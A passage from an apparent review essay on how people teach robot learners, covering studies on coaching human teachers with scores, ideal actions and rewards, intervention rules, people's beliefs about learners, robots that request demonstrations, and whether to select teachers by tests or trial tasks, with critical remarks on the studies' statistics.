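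Their robot was a simulated pendulum with a motor. It had to learn how much torque $u$ to apply at each angle $q$ and speed $\dot q$, using the rule $u=k\sin q+d\,\dot q$. There are only two unknown numbers, $k$ and $d$, so two examples are enough if they are different enough. (Someone working out the prices of apples and pears from two receipts has the same problem, since a second receipt with the same mix of fruit doesn't help.) If $\omega$ is the angle between the two examples, each written as a vector $(\sin q,\dot q)$ and scaled to length 1, the teacher's score is

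$$s=100\,|\sin\omega|$$

When the recorded torques contain random error, the typical error in $k$ and $d$ is proportional to $1/|\sin\omega|$. The error is therefore twice as large at a score of 50 as at a perfect score, and about six times as large at a score of 17.

The 32 participants chose the two examples with sliders, and the computer supplied the torques, so the study tested how well people chose examples, not how well they carried them out. Everyone first taught two skills without help: swinging freely, and moving quickly without overshooting. One group then taught the first skill again with the score on the screen, and could change their examples as often as they liked before submitting them. A control group taught it again without the score. Finally, both groups taught both skills without help.

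With the score visible, the guided group's examples improved by 39 points on average, while the control group's got 4 points worse ($p=0.009$). Once the score was gone, the guided group was only 3 points above its starting level on that skill, not significantly different from the control group. But on the second skill, which it had never practised with the score, the guided group had improved by 35 points, while the control group had got 1 point worse ($p=0.029$).

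This pattern is strange because the score depends only on the two chosen examples, not on the skill. People should have done well on both skills if they had learned the principle and on neither if they had forgotten it. Changes in score varied a lot between people, so one of the two results may be due to chance.

The paper highlights a drop of up to 66.5% in the robot's error. The guided group's robots improved more than the control group's on the guided skill, but the difference wasn't statistically significant ($p=0.062$).

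### Coaching people on actions and rewards

People can see from a score how well they did, but not what to change. Zhu, Sun and Howard (2024) gave more specific feedback in *Using Machine Teaching to Boost Novices' Robot Teaching Skill*. The computer chose the states, and people drew an arrow to show what force or movement the robot arm should produce in each one. During eight practice rounds, the guided group saw the ideal arrow next to their own, while a control group practised without it. The study included two experiments with 32 people each, one on a simulated arm and one on a real arm.

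In the simulation, the improvement lasted after the ideal arrows disappeared. The guided group's error was then 51% lower than at the start on the practised skill and 50% lower on a second skill, while the control group's error barely changed. The difference in improvement between the groups was nearly twice the typical spread within a group, a large effect. On the real arm, the guided group's error on the second skill fell by 77%.

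The abstract gives an improvement of 79% on the practised skill, but that is the average for the last practice round in the two experiments, when the guided group still had the ideal arrows. The paper doesn't report a delay between practice and the final test. The two skills, moving to a point and moving to a line, were closely related.

Sun, Zhu and Howard (2025), in *Training People to Reward Robots*, applied the same approach to rewards. Ten people received guidance and ten didn't. Each saw eight combinations of a robot's position and its next movement, and gave each one a reward with a slider. The robot then learned action values from those eight rewards. When the robot had to reach a point, the ideal reward was

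$$r=-0.01\left(\text{distance}^2+\text{movement}^2\right)$$

with both lengths in millimetres. A 20 mm movement from a position 30 mm away gets a reward of −13, whether the robot moves towards the target or away from it. The learner can work out for itself that moving closer leads to smaller penalties later.

Most people would find this rule odd because they tend to praise steps in the right direction, as the dog trainers in Ho and colleagues' study did. People learn to drop this habit through five stages of guidance, which vary the direction, distance and size of the movement separately before combining them. Their improvement at teaching this kind of learner may have little to do with understanding the task better.

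These are the guided group's changes from before the training to after it:

| Measure | Trained skill (reaching a point) | New skill (reaching a line) |
|---|---|---|
| Error in the rewards people gave | −83% | −64% |
| Error in the robot's path | −89% ($p=0.013$) | −70% ($p=0.27$) |
| Penalty the robot collected under the true reward | −98% ($p=0.006$) | −91% ($p=0.16$) |

The control group showed no significant change. On the new skill, guided people gave better rewards. The abstract reports the 70% figure as a finding, but the improvement in the robot's behaviour wasn't statistically significant. Sun and colleagues suggest that the robot's results are a less sensitive measure because several ways of reaching a line earn the same total reward. A simpler explanation is that ten people are too few when results vary this much.

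The evidence that people gave better rewards is also weaker than it looks. The reported p-values for those changes are about $10^{-13}$ and $5\times10^{-9}$, which are smaller than the Wilcoxon test used here can produce with ten people. The analysis presumably treated each person's eight rewards as if they came from eight different people.

Sun and colleagues coached another ten people to teach the first skill by drawing actions, as in the 2024 study. Robots that learned from these actions followed the ideal path more closely for about the first 2.8 seconds, but robots that learned from rewards did better after that. Coaching people to give rewards may therefore be more useful for longer tasks.

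All three studies come from the same department at King's College London, and their learners had between 2 and 10 numbers to learn. Aoyama and Howard note that researchers can solve the machine-teaching problem only in a limited set of cases. Coaching will matter for a robot controlled by a large neural network only if the habits people learn on small problems also help with large ones, and none of the studies tested that.

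### Rules for when to take over

Written instructions are cheaper than coaching and don't require a known answer. Zhao and colleagues, who developed SiLRI, found that operators could slow down training by correcting every small slip, because the robot came to rely on their help. They wrote a procedure with four rules:

1. Take over completely for the first three to five attempts and finish the task each time.
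2. If the robot later goes badly off course, leave it alone until the attempt runs out of time.
3. If it goes badly off course twice in the same place, step in earlier on the next attempt, where the problem begins.
4. If it fails five attempts in a row, demonstrate the whole task again.

The second rule makes sense for a learner with a reward, which can learn from a failed attempt that its actions didn't work. But a learner that only copies corrections learns nothing from an attempt without any. The researchers used the same procedure for every method to make the comparisons fair, though it may have suited HG-DAgger less well than the others.

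They didn't compare operators with and without the procedure, so its effect is unknown. They also say operators can't follow it strictly in practice. Deciding whether the robot has gone "badly" off course, or has reached "the same" place as before, still takes judgement.

### What people think the learner is doing

Rules like these depend on the teacher reading the learner's behaviour correctly. In *Can You See How I Learn?*, Hilpert, Hou and colleagues (2025) interviewed nine people and then gave a questionnaire to another 34, who watched videos of two simulated robots at early, middle and late stages of learning. One robot cleaned a room without breaking vases, and the other pushed a box of medication across a table.

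People judged the robots' progress well. Their ratings of how much each robot had learned rose over time and reflected which robot was learning faster at each stage. They were less accurate about how the robots learned. Many described trial and error or feedback, which is roughly right, but others described plans and concepts that the robots didn't have. One person thought the cleaning robot had divided the room into quadrants and worked through them in order. Another thought it had learned what furniture was. In the interviews, someone inferred that a similar learner wanted to reach the exit as safely as possible, although its reward didn't include safety.

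The cleaning robot stored a separate value for each action on each floor tile, so learning that one tile held a vase did not help it avoid the next vase. A teacher who believes the robot understands furniture would reasonably stop showing it how to avoid vases long before it had learned to avoid them all.

The questions may have encouraged some of these answers, since "What goals do you think the robot has?" implies that it has goals. The study also doesn't show that people with more accurate beliefs teach better, because participants only watched.

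### Learners that ask for what they need

If people misjudge what a learner needs, the learner can choose the demonstrations instead. EARLY, a method that Hou, Hindriks and colleagues (2024) describe in *Give Me an Example Like This*, measures how uncertain the learner is over a whole attempt of $T$ steps:

$$u=\frac1T\sum_{t}\left|\,r_t+Q(s_{t+1},a_{t+1})-Q(s_t,a_t)\,\right|$$

The learner's values are still unreliable if an action's value differs greatly from the reward plus the value of what comes next. When an attempt is among the more uncertain of the last 20, the learner requests a full demonstration from the starting position of the most uncertain attempt.

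Eighteen people with at least some machine-learning experience used a joystick to guide a simulated agent to a goal. They used EARLY and two other methods. In one, they chose 60 starting positions themselves before training began. In the other, the learner repeatedly handed them control for a few steps at a time.

| Measure | People chose | Learner asked for a few steps | EARLY |
|---|---|---|---|
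| Training steps until success levelled off | 93,000 | 69,000 | 54,000 |
| Human time, relative to EARLY | 2.2 | 3.6 | 1 |
| Mental demand (lower is easier) | 9.1 | 8.3 | 4.6 |

When people chose the starting positions themselves, half tried to spread them evenly. Others picked at random, or looked for positions with several equally good routes. The paper plots one participant's choices, which were very different from EARLY's requests. But people had to choose before the learner had made any attempts, so this doesn't show they would choose badly after watching it. The first method also used a different learning algorithm from the other two, which could explain some of its slower training.

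A robot's request for a particular demonstration can help it learn without teaching the person anything. *Active Robot Curriculum Learning from Online Human Demonstrations* compared EARLY's requests with requests that start close to the goal and gradually move further away. The 26 participants first chose ten demonstrations of a robot arm pushing a cube past an obstacle. They then gave ten that the robot requested, chose another ten themselves, and finally chose ten for a task with an extra obstacle.

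Eight of the 13 people in the easy-to-hard group worked out the pattern in the requests, compared with one of the 13 in the EARLY group. When people went back to choosing for themselves, the median success rate was 90% for the easy-to-hard group's learners and zero for the EARLY group's. On the task with the extra obstacle, the medians were 45% and zero.

Most of that difference may come from the algorithms rather than the teachers, because the researchers trained each group's learners with that group's own algorithm. Even with an expert's demonstrations, EARLY reached only about 40% on the first task, compared with 100% for the easy-to-hard method. A fairer measure is how much each group's learners improved between the first and second sets of freely chosen demonstrations. The median improvement was 15 percentage points in the easy-to-hard group and zero in the EARLY group. However, better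 teaching may not show up in this measure when the algorithm still fails. No group practised without requests, so some of the 15 points could also come from practice with the joystick.

Showing people more of what the learner is doing might help them understand its requests, but the evidence so far is discouraging. Both groups in this study could see which starting positions the robot had requested, yet almost no one could make sense of EARLY's requests. In the arrow-drawing experiments of Zhu and colleagues, the control group watched the robot perform what it had just learned and didn't clearly improve. Most of them kept changing the direction of their arrows and never tried changing the length. They could tell from the replay that something was wrong, but not what it was, which the guided group could see from the ideal arrow. Hilpert and colleagues suggest displays that address specific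 misunderstandings, such as whether the robot is acting on past experience or on an expected outcome, but they haven't tested any.

### Choosing the teachers

Instead of training teachers, a developer could test applicants and keep the best. The main evidence for an ability test is the link between cognitive tests and results in GUIDE, where the reported p-value implies a correlation of about 0.45. If a developer kept the top 30% of applicants on such a test, and test scores and teaching results were both normally distributed, the standard deviation of the chosen teachers' results would still be 92% of that for all applicants. About 29% of the chosen teachers would do worse than the average applicant, and about 41% of the rejected applicants would have done better than that average.

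Choosing consistent raters for language models is even harder, because background and personality explained almost none of the differences in their consistency. InstructGPT's raters had passed a screening test, but they agreed with one another slightly less often than a second group who hadn't taken it.

A trial task measures teaching more directly. Each applicant trains a small learner, and the developer compares the results. The developer should measure the learner's performance rather than the applicant's, because two Keepaway players of about equal skill gave their learners very different head starts.

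Luck makes trials less reliable, since the same teacher can get different results from one training run to the next. If half the variation in results came from lasting differences between people and half from luck, one trial's result would have a correlation of 0.5 with the next, making a trial hardly better than the cognitive tests as a predictor. Averaging three trials would raise the correlation with the next result to 0.61, but would require three times as many trials. The actual share due to luck is unknown, and the comparison of two SiLRI operators was too small to estimate it.

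Selection also narrows the range of people who teach. Tests of reflexes and mental rotation would probably exclude many older people. People chosen for similar abilities may be more likely to make the same mistakes, which the learner can't remove by averaging over its teachers.

The main argument against selecting teachers is that it defeats the purpose of a method meant for ordinary users. Researchers developed learning from demonstrations and feedback largely so that people who can't program could adapt a robot to their own needs. Sun and colleagues argue that giving such robots to non-experts requires ways to train those users. For example, someone who uses a robot to hand them medication can't leave all the teaching to a person with quicker reflexes, because the user knows best how far they can reach and which movements hurt.

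This objection doesn't apply to a factory that trains one policy and copies it to a thousand robots. The factory needs only a few good teachers and can run several trials to find them. But if its developers then sell the same learning method for home use, the results from their chosen teachers will probably overstate how well it works there.
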